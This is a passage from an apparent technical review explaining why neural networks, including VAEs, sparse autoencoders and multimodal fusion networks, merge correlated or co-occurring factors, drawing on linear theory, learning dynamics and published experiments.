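The 45° rotation also depends on x and y having equal influence on the input. Suppose x changes the pixels ten times as much as y does, and in a perpendicular direction. The latent along the first principal axis then encodes x almost exactly, but the latent along the second still mixes both factors, because it encodes roughly y − 0.9x, the part of y that x does not predict.

Lucas and colleagues find that a linear model without the penalty can also treat low-variance axes as noise if its noise level is fixed too high. The penalty, which researchers often blame for dropped latents, is therefore not the only cause. Wang and Ziyin checked their thresholds on small nonlinear VAEs. When they raised β on images of handwritten digits, the generated digits lost variety and became blurred, roughly as the linear theory predicted.

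### Learning the difference takes 19 times as long

Even a network with enough capacity to encode both axes learns them at different speeds. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) analysed networks with several linear layers and found that the time to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its strength. Their main derivation assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, which would remove the effect we are interested in. In *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018) extended the analysis to autoencoders with inputs of unequal variance.

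Let u be the fraction of an axis that the network reconstructs, so that u = 0 means nothing and u = 1 means perfect reconstruction. If the encoder and decoder weights start small and equal, u follows

τ du/dt = 2λu(1 − u)

where τ depends on the learning rate. The time needed to get from u₀ to u₁ is

(τ/2λ) ln [u₁(1 − u₀) / (u₀(1 − u₁))]

The logarithm is the same for both axes if they start at the same u₀, so the difference takes 1.9/0.1 = 19 times as long as the sum.

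Suppose both axes start at u = 0.001. The sum reaches 0.95 after about 2.6τ. By then the difference has risen only to 0.0017, and it doesn't reach 0.95 until about 49τ. The reconstruction error has already fallen by almost 95%, so the training curve looks nearly flat. If we stop training here, the network encodes little except the sum. The mixing is still reversible in principle, since a trace of the difference remains in the hidden layer, but a small amount of noise would obscure it.

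Noisy inputs and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can make this permanent. In the analysis by Pretorius and colleagues, adding noise of variance ε to the inputs limits u to λ/(λ + ε). With ε = 0.1, u can reach 0.95 for the sum but only 0.5 for the difference. Weight decay of strength γ limits u to 1 − γ/λ, so it removes the difference entirely once γ reaches 0.1.

The factor of 19 assumes plain gradient descent with small steps and starting weights that line up with the principal axes. Saxe and colleagues found that their formula also approximated learning from small random weights and in one nonlinear network, though they expected the nonlinear result to depend on the task. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They derived that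 an axis with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to reach the right variance in the generated samples. Experiments with a deep fully connected network confirmed this, but in convolutional networks, which process small patches of the image, many axes emerged almost together. The learning-speed argument may therefore explain little of the merging in convolutional image models.

### Why an independent prior favours entanglement

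The VAE's prior is another reason for merging. This reason applies to nonlinear networks and does not depend on a shortage of space or time. Suppose one latent encodes only x and another encodes only y. The prior makes these latents independent, so x and y are also independent in images generated by sampling from it. If x and y are correlated in the training images, the model generates their combinations in the wrong proportions, including many that are rare in the data.

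Proposition 1 of Träuble and colleagues makes this precise. It assumes that

- the prior over the latents treats them as independent,
- the true factors are not independent, and
- a smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse can turn the true distribution of the factors into the prior.

Under these assumptions, a model can match the data distribution only if its latents are entangled, meaning that at least one latent responds to several factors or one factor affects several latents. The proof uses the change-of-variables formula for probability distributions. If each latent z_i depends only on its own factor, then independent latents imply independent factors, which contradicts the assumption that the factors are dependent. The invertible map gives an entangled model that matches the distribution exactly.

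If x and y follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.9, the best model with separate latents gives each factor the right distribution but leaves out the correlation. If each image determines its factors, this model's average log-likelihood is −½ ln(1 − 0.9²) = 0.83 nats per image below the optimum, or about 1.2 bits. At a correlation of 0.3, the shortfall is only 0.05 nats, which other influences on training could easily outweigh.

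This mixing loses no information, because the map from factors to latents is invertible. The proposition does not determine which mixture the network will use. In the example, the scaled sum and difference match the prior, but so do x and (y − 0.9x)/√0.19. Factors that are independent of the rest can still have their own latents. If only x and y are correlated, a representation with one block for x and y and another for z can fit the data perfectly, so correlation can produce the partly factorized form that Liang and colleagues describe.

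The result depends on the fixed independent prior. A model that can learn a correlated prior does not have to mix the factors to match the data. The proposition also describes the best possible fit, which training may not reach. Träuble and colleagues therefore ran experiments to test whether the usual disentanglement methods could counteract this bias.

### The 2021 experiments

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without supervision. They used three standard image datasets, Shapes3D (rendered objects in a coloured room), dSprites (flat shapes) and MPI3D (a robot arm). In each training set they correlated one pair of factors and drew the others uniformly and independently. The pairs were object size and viewing angle on Shapes3D, orientation and horizontal position on dSprites, and the arm's two degrees of freedom on MPI3D. Two more versions of Shapes3D correlated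 object colour with size in one and with viewing angle in the other.

To correlate factors c₁ and c₂, they sampled each combination with a probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

where α makes the two ranges match. A small σ concentrates the images near a diagonal line. They used σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, measured relative to the factors' range, and an uncorrelated version. For factors with many evenly spaced values, these settings correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16. The strongest setting also makes some combinations so rare that they are practically missing, which may matter separately from the correlation.

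The six unsupervised methods were β-VAE, FactorVAE, AnnealedVAE, DIP-VAE-I, DIP-VAE-II and β-TC-VAE. All are VAEs with a loss modified to encourage separate latents. Each model had ten latents. Training each method with six settings of its main parameter and five random starts per setting gave 180 models for each dataset and correlation strength.

The table shows the mean pairwise entanglement score, which is higher when two factors are encoded in the same latents. For comparison, the rows labelled "other pairs" give the median over the uncorrelated pairs.

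| Dataset and pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D, other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites, orientation and position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites, other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two degrees of freedom | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| MPI3D, other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

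On Shapes3D, the effect is large and limited to the correlated pair. The versions with object colour gave similar results, with the correlated pair scoring 0.29 and 0.25 at the strongest correlation and the other pairs scoring at most 0.10. The correlated pair's score rises by only 0.06 on dSprites and 0.04 on MPI3D.

The size of the effect depends partly on how the score measures a latent's importance. The table uses importances from a decision-tree probe. With mutual information instead, the score for the dSprites pair rises from 0.14 to 0.34, a larger increase than on Shapes3D, where it rises from 0.17 to 0.28. The mutual-information score is harder to interpret, because correlation between the factors can raise it even without merging. On MPI3D, this score is 0.49 for the arm's two degrees of freedom even without correlation, so something other than correlation must link them.

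All six methods merged the correlated pair on Shapes3D. FactorVAE, which penalizes statistical dependence among the latents, had the lowest score without correlation (0.03) and the highest at σ = 0.2 (0.48). We would expect this from the argument about the prior, since separate latents for correlated factors would be dependent and incur the penalty. But the two DIP-VAE methods, which penalize correlated latents, did not merge the pair more than β-VAE did.

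Träuble and colleagues also varied one latent at a time and looked at the reconstructed images. On Shapes3D with strong correlation, two latents typically encoded both size and viewing angle. One followed the diagonal along which the training images lay, so both factors changed together. The other followed the perpendicular direction and covered only the narrow spread around the diagonal. These are the sum and difference axes of the linear example. Because the models usually kept both axes, the mixing was largely reversible, and they could even reconstruct some combinations absent from training. With weaker correlation (σ = 0.7), the best model did not mix the two factors this way.

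### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

If the independent prior causes the merging, methods that do not require independence should be less affected by correlation. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports such a result for a method that rewards latents that can be recombined into valid images and does not penalize correlations between them. On Shapes3D, the method's average DCI disentanglement score was 0.84 without correlation, and 0.80, 0.81 and 0.80 with one, two and three correlated pairs of factors. The correlations used σ = 0.1, which would be stronger than in any of the unsupervised settings above if σ means the same thing in both.

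With one correlated pair, a network could merge the two factors and still have an average DCI score of 0.80. The result with three pairs is more informative. If the pairs covered all six factors and every latent drew equally on both members of a pair, DCI would be at most 1 − log₆ 2 = 0.61. The reported 0.80 makes complete merging unlikely, but it comes from only three training runs per setting and does not rule out partial merging.

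Theory also shows that correlated factors can sometimes be recovered without labels. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem about factors whose distribution has sudden jumps. If the jumps in each factor occur at values that do not depend on the other factors, a method can recover which interval each factor falls in, even after a smooth invertible distortion. The factors need not be independent. The theorem does not apply to the normal distribution in the example, which has no jumps.

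Results from a different kind of autoencoder suggest that merging depends on how many dimensions the network has. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to record which of 10,000 words occur in a Wikipedia passage, using far fewer dimensions than words. The networks placed words that occur together in similar directions, so that "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". Words formed clear clusters by meaning when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay to training brought them back.

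In a smaller test by Prieto and colleagues, twelve features were correlated in a cycle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged them in a circle that followed the correlations. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs. With twelve, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction, although the correlations in the data had not changed. These autoencoders have no prior that requires independent latents, so the features separated because the network had enough dimensions to represent them without merging them.

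Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found something similar in sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a language model's activations into interpretable parts. In one test, a feature was active 20% of the time when another feature was present and 10% of the time otherwise. A sparse autoencoder with a single latent mixed the two features unless a strong penalty on active latents prevented this. An autoencoder with enough latents for both features separated them despite the correlation.

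Chanin and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The true features of a language model are unknown, so they added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and measured how far the old latents shifted along the new directions. On Gemma, the shift was larger than expected by chance at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and it was much larger in the narrow autoencoders. This is evidence that the autoencoders merge features, but it does not show that the language model itself does.

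### Is a merged code an error?

If new data have the same correlations as the training data, a merged code can describe them efficiently. In the linear example, replacing two numbers with one loses 5% of the variance. Wang and Ziyin add that dropping weak axes may even be desirable, because it can remove noise. But the difference between two correlated factors is not always noise. In Träuble and colleagues' example of body height and foot length, a single "size" latent describes most people well but cannot represent a tall person with small feet.

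A merged code works less well when the correlation changes. If x and y become independent, their sum explains only 50% of each factor's variance instead of 95%. Träuble and colleagues also point out that a merged code makes it harder to change one factor while holding the other fixed, and can let a protected attribute such as sex influence a prediction about something else. In their experiments, a measure of this unfairness rose with the strength of the correlation.

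A network can also merge factors when it has labels for both. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, demonstrate this with linear regression. The task is to estimate two factors with a correlation of 0.8 from a noisy measurement of each. The best estimate of the first factor is 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other one, because the other measurement helps compensate for the noise. This mixing is reversible and fits the training data best, explaining 91.9% of the variance, but it explains only 87.6% when the factors become uncorrelated. A regression that uses only each factor's own measurement explains 90.9% in both cases.

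In the same example, Funke and colleagues find that requiring the two estimates to be independent lowers the explained variance to 69.8% on the training data and 65.0% after the correlation disappears. Independence is the wrong requirement because accurate estimates of correlated factors must themselves be correlated. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) also notes that forcing the representations of correlated attributes to be independent removes information about them.

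## Does correlation matter, or the combinations missing from the data?

Raising the correlation between factors often also leaves fewer combinations in the data. In the strongest setting that Träuble and colleagues used, a combination in the far corner of the range was about 270,000 times less likely than one on the diagonal. Dorrell and colleagues found that in a simple kind of autoencoder, each unit encodes a single factor when every extreme combination occurs in the data, however strong the correlation. When some extreme combinations are missing, whether units encode single factors also depends on the correlation.

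### An autoencoder that pays for activity

The autoencoder is linear, has more units than factors, and must reconstruct the factors s exactly from activations z that are never negative:

z = W_in s + b_in, s = W_out z + b_out, z ≥ 0

Many networks satisfy these conditions. Dorrell and colleagues study the one that minimizes

⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

where ⟨ ⟩ is the average over the data and λ sets the price of large weights. Both conditions come from neuroscience, since neurons cannot fire at negative rates and firing costs energy. Artificial networks have rough equivalents in ReLU and weight decay. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) had already shown that nonnegativity and an energy cost make single units selective for single factors, but only for independent factors.

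If we fix how strongly the network encodes each factor, the weight penalty is lowest whenever the factors' directions in activation space are perpendicular. Separate units for s₁ and s₂ meet this condition, but so do two units that encode s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂. Since both encodings have the same weight penalty, the choice between them depends on the activations, and λ drops out of the final condition.

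### The bias of a mixed unit

Suppose s₁ and s₂ each have mean 0 and range from −1 to 1. A unit for s₁ needs a bias of 1 to stay nonnegative, so its activation is s₁ + 1. A unit that encodes s₂ with a negative sign has activation 1 − s₂. For a mixed unit with weights (1, −1), the smallest bias that keeps it nonnegative is −m, where m is the minimum of s₁ − s₂ in the data.

If the corner s₁ = −1, s₂ = 1 occurs in the data, m is −2 and the mixed unit's activation is s₁ − s₂ + 2, the sum of the two separate activations. The square of a sum of nonnegative numbers is at least the sum of their squares, so the mixed unit uses more energy. If the corner is missing, the mixed unit can have a smaller bias, which lowers its activation on every input.

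To compare the costs exactly, let c be the mean of the product s₁s₂. The two separate units use ⟨s₁²⟩ + ⟨s₂²⟩ + 2, and the mixed unit uses ⟨s₁²⟩ + ⟨s₂²⟩ − 2c + m². Separate units are therefore cheaper in this direction if

m² − 2c > 2

| Support | m | c | m² − 2c | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corners | −2 | 0.3 | 3.4 | Separate |
| All corners | −2 | 0.9 | 2.2 | Separate |
| One corner cut | −1.5 | 0.1 | 2.05 | Separate |
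| One corner cut | −1.5 | 0.3 | 1.65 | Mixed |
| Deeper cut | −1.25 | 0 | 1.56 | Mixed |

When every corner is present, any c below 1 passes, and c reaches 1 only if the two factors are always equal. The result depends on the correlation once the corner is cut. If each factor has a variance of 1/3, as it does when its values are spread evenly, c = 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, and c = 0.3 to 0.9.

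A single mixed unit cannot replace both separate units, because the network must still recover both factors. But the network can move a small part of each factor's encoding into a mixed unit. When m² − 2c is below 2, this saves energy and hardly changes the weight penalty, so a network with only separate units cannot be optimal.

Positive correlation favors the weights (1, −1) because s₁ − s₂ then varies less. It disfavors the weights (1, 1), for which the condition is m² + 2c > 2, with m now the minimum of s₁ + s₂. Positively correlated data also tend to lack the corners where one factor is high and the other low, and a (1, −1) unit benefits from those gaps. The normal distribution with correlation 0.9 from the previous section is an extreme case. In a sample whose largest deviations are about four standard deviations, m is about −1.8, so m² − 2c is about 1.4. The separate units' squared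 biases add up to about 32, so mixing is strongly favored.

Factors can also mix when they are uncorrelated. Let s₁ = cos t and s₂ = cos 2t over a full cycle. Their mean product is zero, but s₂ is 1 whenever s₁ is −1, so they are never both −1. With weights (1, 0.2), the minimum of their weighted sum is −0.8, so the mixed unit's squared bias is 0.64, compared with 1 + 0.04 for separate units. Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, to produce two waves. Units mixed the waves when one frequency was a whole-number multiple of the other and separated them when the ratio was irrational, in which case the waves come arbitrarily close to every pair of values.

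### The theorem and its ellipse

Theorem 2.1 of Dorrell and colleagues extends the comparison to any number of factors and any weights. Subtract each factor's mean, and flip its sign if necessary so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. In the optimal network, each unit then depends on at most one factor if and only if

(min w·s)² + Σ_(j≠k) w_j w_k ⟨s_j s_k⟩ > Σ_j (w_j min s_j)²

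for every weight vector w that mixes factors. (A w with only one nonzero entry can make the two sides equal.) One failure is enough to make some mixing optimal.

Checking only equal weights can therefore miss a failure. Suppose c = 0 and the data fill the square, except that s₂ is never positive when s₁ is below −0.9. The weights (1, −1) pass easily, with m = −1.9 and m² = 3.61. But the weights (1, −0.1) fail, because m = −1 and m² = 1, which is less than 1 + 0.01. A unit for s₁ can then include a little of s₂ without needing a larger bias.

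Theorem 2.2 gives an equivalent test that covers all directions at once. It uses a matrix F with the squared minima (min s_j)² on the diagonal and −⟨s_j s_k⟩ elsewhere. The points y with yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 usually form an ellipse. Units separate if and only if this ellipse lies inside the *convex hull* of the data, the region a rubber band stretched around the data points would enclose. If F has a negative eigenvalue, the points y form an unbounded curve instead, and mixing is always optimal.

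In the example with range −1 to 1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1 when c = 0. Positive c stretches it towards the corners (−1, 1) and (1, −1), reaching √(1 + c) from the centre. A straight cut at m = −1.5 lies 1.06 from the centre. When c = 0.1, the ellipse reaches 1.05 and fits inside the hull. When c = 0.3, it reaches 1.14 and crosses the cut. Large holes inside the hull don't affect the result, because only the outer boundary matters.

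Dorrell and colleagues tested the theorem on generated datasets by numerically finding the network that used the least energy. In one dataset, removing a single data point changed the best representation from separate to mixed. Across many datasets, the inequalities correctly predicted which ones would produce separate representations, and larger violations of them came with stronger mixing. The overall statistical dependence between the factors did not predict the outcome.

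Their Corollary 2.3 covers the simplest case, in which all extreme corners occur and units always separate. They state the condition for pairs of factors, which is not enough for three or more. Let s₁ and s₂ be +1 or −1 in all four combinations, and let s₃ = s₁s₂. Every pair of factors then shows all four of its corners, and no two factors are correlated. But the sum s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is never below −1, so the weights (1, 1, 1) violate the inequality, with 1 on the left and 3 on the right. A code with one unit for each of the four combinations has an energy of 4, while three separate units of the same encoding strength have an energy of 6. The corollary therefore needs every joint corner of all the factors to occur.

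### When only some factors mix

A broken inequality shows that some mixing is optimal, but not which blocks result. We can say more when the data lack some combinations of x and y, but every value of z occurs with every pair of x and y that is present. The activation of any unit that mixes z with x or y is the sum of a part that depends on x and y and a part that depends on z. Some input minimizes both parts at once, so we can divide the bias between them so that each stays nonnegative. Two units that carry the parts separately then use less energy than the mixed unit, and the weight penalty does not rise.

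So z gets its own units, while x and y may share theirs. The representation has this partly factorized form, [b_xy, b_z], no matter how strongly z is correlated with x and y. How x and y are divided among their units remains open.

The result concerns individual units, so T may only reorder them. In this model, the network must reconstruct every factor exactly with a linear readout, so a linear map can always undo any mixing of x and y that missing combinations cause.

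### Cutting corners in nonlinear networks

Dorrell and colleagues then tested whether nonlinear networks behave in the same way. They changed the training data in three ways:

- cutting a corner, which removes extreme combinations,
- removing central data, which leaves the outer boundary largely intact,
- adding correlation while keeping the full range of combinations.

All three make the factors statistically dependent. The resulting networks were compared at equal levels of dependence, using the CInfoM score to measure how far each unit specializes in one factor.

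The simplest task uses 9 × 9-pixel images with one pixel switched on. Each image consists of nine regions, and the network must output which region contains the pixel ("where") and the pixel's position within it ("what"), each as a number from one to nine. The network has 25 hidden ReLU units and a linear output, and its loss penalizes squared weights and squared activations. When all 81 combinations of "what" and "where" were equally common, the hidden units split into one group for "what" and another for "where".

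Removing one corner combination did not break this separation, but removing more produced mixed units. The linear theory also predicts that one missing point is harmless, because on a grid scaled to run from −1 to 1, removing it raises m only from −2 to about −1.75. Removing points along the diagonals, from the middle outwards, did not force the units to mix, even when one point at each of the four corners was also removed. Duplicating the combinations along a diagonal to add correlation caused less mixing than a corner cut with the same amount of dependence.

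The second task was to reconstruct three factors, each with 21 values, through six latents. The network was nonlinear, with penalties for negative latents, active latents and large weights. The third task used 12,288 rendered images from Isaac3D, in which six factors varied. Its autoencoder had 12 latents, each restricted to ten values, and used weight decay.

Dorrell and colleagues plot the scores as curves against the amount of dependence. In all three tasks, removing the corners of the factors' joint range lowered CInfoM sharply, more than the other two changes did. The difficulty of estimating CInfoM for dependent factors is unlikely to explain this difference, since the comparison holds the dependence equal. Correlation that left the full range intact still lowered CInfoM somewhat, whereas the linear theory predicts no such drop. The experiments therefore support the theory's ranking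 of the three changes but not its exact threshold.

When networks learned the what-and-where task without the two constraints, single units responded to both "what" and "where", even though the factors were independent and no combination was missing. A full range of combinations therefore does not make units specialize unless something also discourages mixed units.

### Mixed tuning in the brain

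Neuroscientists have reported conflicting results about grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves. In an experiment by Butler and colleagues, rewards rotated the cells' firing pattern but left it purely spatial. In an experiment by Boccara and colleagues, the pattern shifted towards the rewards, so the cells encoded both position and reward. Dorrell and colleagues point out that the second experiment fixed the reward locations for a day, which made some combinations of position and reward impossible. The first experiment made some combinations more likely than others, but all of them were possible.

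The difference also appeared in linear recurrent networks trained on simulated rooms. Position and reward stayed in separate units as the share of rooms with fixed rewards increased, until every room had fixed rewards. Recordings from monkeys fit the theory less well. In a task with two independently chosen colours, about 20% of the colour-tuned neurons responded to both, although the theory predicts that each would respond to only one.

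### Factors that overlap in the input

The theorem assumes that each factor changes the input in a direction perpendicular to the others. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends it to inputs in which these directions overlap. Because training penalizes large weights, the network tends to encode factors in similar directions when they change the input in similar directions.

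For two factors with range −1 to 1 and equal variance v, we can read their condition as a correction to c. Let a be the dot product of the factors' directions in the input, each of length 1. The earlier conditions still apply if we replace c with

c − a(v + 1 + 2λ/(1 − a²))

The cut corner with c = 0.3 failed before, but with v = 1/3, a = 0.3 and a very small λ, the corrected value is about −0.1, so m² − 2c becomes 2.45 and separate units are optimal again. Overlap can also have the opposite effect. With c = 0 and a = 0.8, the corrected value is below −1, so the weights (1, 1) fail even though every corner is present. A full range of combinations therefore doesn't guarantee that separate units are optimal when the factors' directions overlap strongly in the input.

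### Why variational autoencoders can still merge such factors

Suppose two factors are correlated but every combination of their values occurs, and they change the input by equal amounts in perpendicular directions. The theory of Dorrell and colleagues predicts that the network will encode them in separate units. A linear VAE that keeps both latents mixes the factors instead, and Träuble and colleagues argue that mixing also gives a higher likelihood when the prior is independent. These results are compatible because the networks minimize different losses.

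*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* notes that a VAE also penalizes active latents. But its latents can be negative, so a mixed latent needs no bias to stay above zero, and a missing corner does not reduce the penalty on it in this way. The VAE's independent prior adds a pressure that depends on how often each combination occurs, including combinations well inside the range. This pressure remains even when every combination occurs, if their frequencies make the factors dependent.

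The experiments of Träuble and colleagues fit this explanation. In their two weaker settings, the data still included the far corners, which were about 4% and 36% as likely as the diagonal. The VAEs still merged object size and viewing angle more than they did without correlation. Training methods that enforce a factorized support, rather than independence, don't penalize latents merely for being correlated.

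Ordinary ReLU networks meet only some of the theory's conditions. Their activations are nonnegative, but *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* notes that machine-learning researchers penalize activations less often than weights. In the linear model, a penalty on weights alone does not favour separate units over mixed units with perpendicular directions. The theory therefore gives no firm prediction for a ReLU network trained with weight decay alone, even if its training data contain every combination.

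## What happens when a network merges its inputs early?

A network merges its inputs early when its first layers combine inputs that carry different factors. Liang and colleagues propose early merging as a second cause of partial factorization, alongside correlation, but do not test it. Early merging allows factors to mix but does not force them to. In the simplest networks, the factors stay distinguishable if the network has to output them separately, and they merge if the outputs use them only in combination.

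### Operations that lose information

Suppose two units carry x and y. Average pooling replaces them with their mean, so x = 3, y = 5 and x = 4, y = 4 both become 4. Max pooling keeps the larger value, so x = 3, y = 5 and x = 1, y = 5 both become 5. Later layers cannot distinguish the inputs in either pair. Liang and colleagues group pooling with striding, in which a layer skips some positions, but a layer that keeps the unit for x and skips the unit for y loses y without mixing it with x.

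Saturation doesn't mix factors that are in separate units. If one unit carries x and the other carries y, ReLU turns both x = −1, y = 2 and x = −4, y = 2 into the activations 0 and 2. This loses part of x, but each unit still depends on only one factor. If the units carry x + y and x − y instead, ReLU turns both x = 1, y = 2 and x = 0, y = 3 into 3 and 0, so a later layer can't recover either factor from those activations.

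A layer that narrows from two units to one can merge the factors x and y by keeping only 2x + y. The inputs x = 1, y = 3 and x = 2, y = 1 then both give 5. The layer could also keep x alone, which loses y but doesn't mix the two factors.

An invertible layer can combine two factors without losing either. For example, it can map (x, y) to (x, y + x²). The input (2, 1) becomes (2, 5), and subtracting 2² from 5 recovers y = 1. The layer is therefore fully factorized if T may be nonlinear, but not if T must be linear, because any weighted sum of the outputs that contains y also contains x². Liang and colleagues add that the factors stay recoverable only if later training does not remove one of the dimensions.

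### What a shared hidden layer learns

A small linear network shows when merging in the first layer loses information. The network has one hidden layer and predicts ax + by from x and y, which are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Hidden unit i has activation p_i x + q_i y, and the output multiplies this activation by v_i and adds up the units. Let e_x = a − Σ v_i p_i and e_y = b − Σ v_i q_i be the remaining errors in the weights for x and y. Gradient descent with small steps then follows

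τ dp_i/dt = v_i e_x

τ dq_i/dt = v_i e_y

τ dv_i/dt = p_i e_x + q_i e_y

If all weights start small, e_x is close to a and e_y is close to b at first, so p_i and q_i grow in the ratio a : b in every unit. The part of the weights that does not fit this ratio stays as small as it was at the start.

If a = 3 and b = 4, and a single hidden unit starts with p = 0.01, q = −0.01 and v = 0.01, training brings p to about 1.34, q to about 1.79 and v to about 2.24, so the unit computes a multiple of 3x + 4y. In a wider layer, each unit computes its own multiple of the same sum. The inputs x = 4, y = 0 and x = 0, y = 3 then produce almost the same activations throughout the layer. Several units together may still preserve a slight difference between the two inputs because of their starting weights, and larger starting weights would preserve more of it.

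Now suppose the network has one output for ax and another for by. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) uses the solution that Saxe and colleagues found for such networks, in which each independent pattern linking inputs to outputs grows at its own speed. Here the two patterns are x and y, so the hidden layer keeps two dimensions. Single units may still mix the factors, because the starting weights determine how much of each pattern a unit carries. In both cases the first layer merges the inputs, but the mixing can be undone when the outputs are separate.

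Adding a third factor produces partial factorization. If the network receives x, y and z and must output ax + by and z, its hidden layer learns two patterns, ax + by and z. This has the form [b_xy(x, y), b_z(z)] that Liang and colleagues describe. The architecture merges all three inputs at the same point, so early merging alone cannot explain why x and y share a block while z has its own. They share a block because the outputs depend on x and y only through their weighted sum.

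*Progressive Fusion for Multimodal Integration* (2022) compares this kind of network with one that has a separate branch for each input. In the linear case, the branched network is the merged network with some weights fixed at zero, namely those that connect one input to the other's units. A network that merges early can therefore represent everything that a branched network of the same size can, including a hidden layer with separate units for x and y. The branched network keeps the factors apart up to the point where it combines them. If it then outputs only ax + by, it loses the same information one step later. (Later layers can also mix factors that earlier layers kept apart.)

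### The cost of merging late

Engineers often have to choose between early and late fusion when a network receives several *modalities*, such as images and sound. Early fusion combines them in the first layer, while late fusion gives each modality its own branch and combines the branches at the end. In *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024) found that linear networks with early fusion learn both modalities at almost the same time. With late fusion, they learn one modality, then the other after a delay.

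The delay is easy to calculate for two single-number inputs. Suppose the target is x + y, x has a standard deviation of 2, y has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. The covariance of the target is 4 + 2ρ with x and 1 + 2ρ with y. The branch for x therefore grows faster and soon explains everything it can, including the part of y that x predicts. Only a covariance of 1 − ρ² then remains to drive the branch for y. If the starting weights are small, the ratio of the two learning times is

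t_y / t_x = 1 + [(4 + 2ρ) − (1 + 2ρ)] / (1 − ρ²) = 1 + 3 / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation | Learning time for y, relative to x |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 16.8 |
| 1 | Never learned |

During the delay, the branch for x compensates for the missing y. At a correlation of 0.9, its weight rises to 1.45, above the correct value of 1, and falls back only when the branch for y catches up. The branch still depends on x alone, so the representation is cleanly separated even while the weight on x is too large.

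Zhang and colleagues conclude that correlation between the modalities lengthens the delay, but this assumes that each modality's covariance with the target stays the same. If modalities x and y have equal variance and the target is 2x + y, the ratio falls from 2 without correlation to about 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9. It falls because the correlation also makes the two covariances more similar, which shortens the delay by more than the correlation otherwise lengthens it.

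The modality that the network learns first may be the less useful one. Let x and y be uncorrelated inputs from two modalities, with variances of 4 and 1, and let the target be x + 3y. The network learns x first because its covariance with the target is 4, compared with 3 for y, even though x contributes only 4 to the target's variance and y contributes 9. With plenty of data, the network eventually learns both, but with too little, it may overfit x before it has learned y. Stopping training early then leaves a network that uses only x, while continuing can worsen its predictions on new data.

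*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports a more extreme failure on an image-classification task with three artificial modalities. In the most unequal version, the branch for the modality with 99% of the data reached only 2.6% accuracy inside a late-fusion network, while a separate network trained on that modality alone reached 74.4%. The late-fusion network apparently fitted its training data before any branch had learned useful features. When the split was less unequal, the branches with more data performed better, as expected. Separate branches prevent a modality's units from responding to other modalities without guaranteeing that those units encode anything useful.

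Zhang and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks. Two-layer ReLU networks that learned a linear target followed nearly the same course as the linear ones, but at about half the speed. In a more realistic test, deep ReLU networks received two images of handwritten digits, one of which could be noisy. As the merging point moved from the earliest layer to the latest, the average ratio of learning times rose from 1.30 to 6.38 in fully connected networks and from 1.04 to 2.53 in convolutional ones. Most of the rise came from the two latest merging points.

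Early fusion did worse on a task that required different computations for each input. The target was the sum of a linear input and the XOR (true when exactly one is true) of two binary values. Two-layer ReLU networks with late fusion always learned it. Networks with early fusion did not form consistent XOR features, and they sometimes failed completely when the linear input had a large variance, because they got stuck using that input alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fusion depth involves a trade-off, since early fusion helps a network use all its inputs while late fusion helps it extract the features specific to each one.

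### Varying only the depth of merging

Most comparisons of early and late fusion also change the architecture in other ways. Barnum, Talukder and Yue (2020), in *On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning*, avoided this by starting with one network and fixing certain weights at zero. The network was given an image of a handwritten digit and a recording of someone speaking the same digit, and had to identify it. Depending on which weights were zero, the network combined the two inputs in the first layer, in the second, or only in the fully connected layers at the end.

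Barnum and colleagues added noise to both inputs and tested each version of the network at many noise levels. Merging in the first layer was always at least as accurate as merging at the end. It was also more accurate than merging in the second layer, except when the sound was much noisier than in training. We might expect this when both inputs carry the same factor, the digit, because the network can use each input to make up for noise in the other. We can learn less from this experiment about factors that a network should keep apart, such as the handwriting and the speaker's voice.

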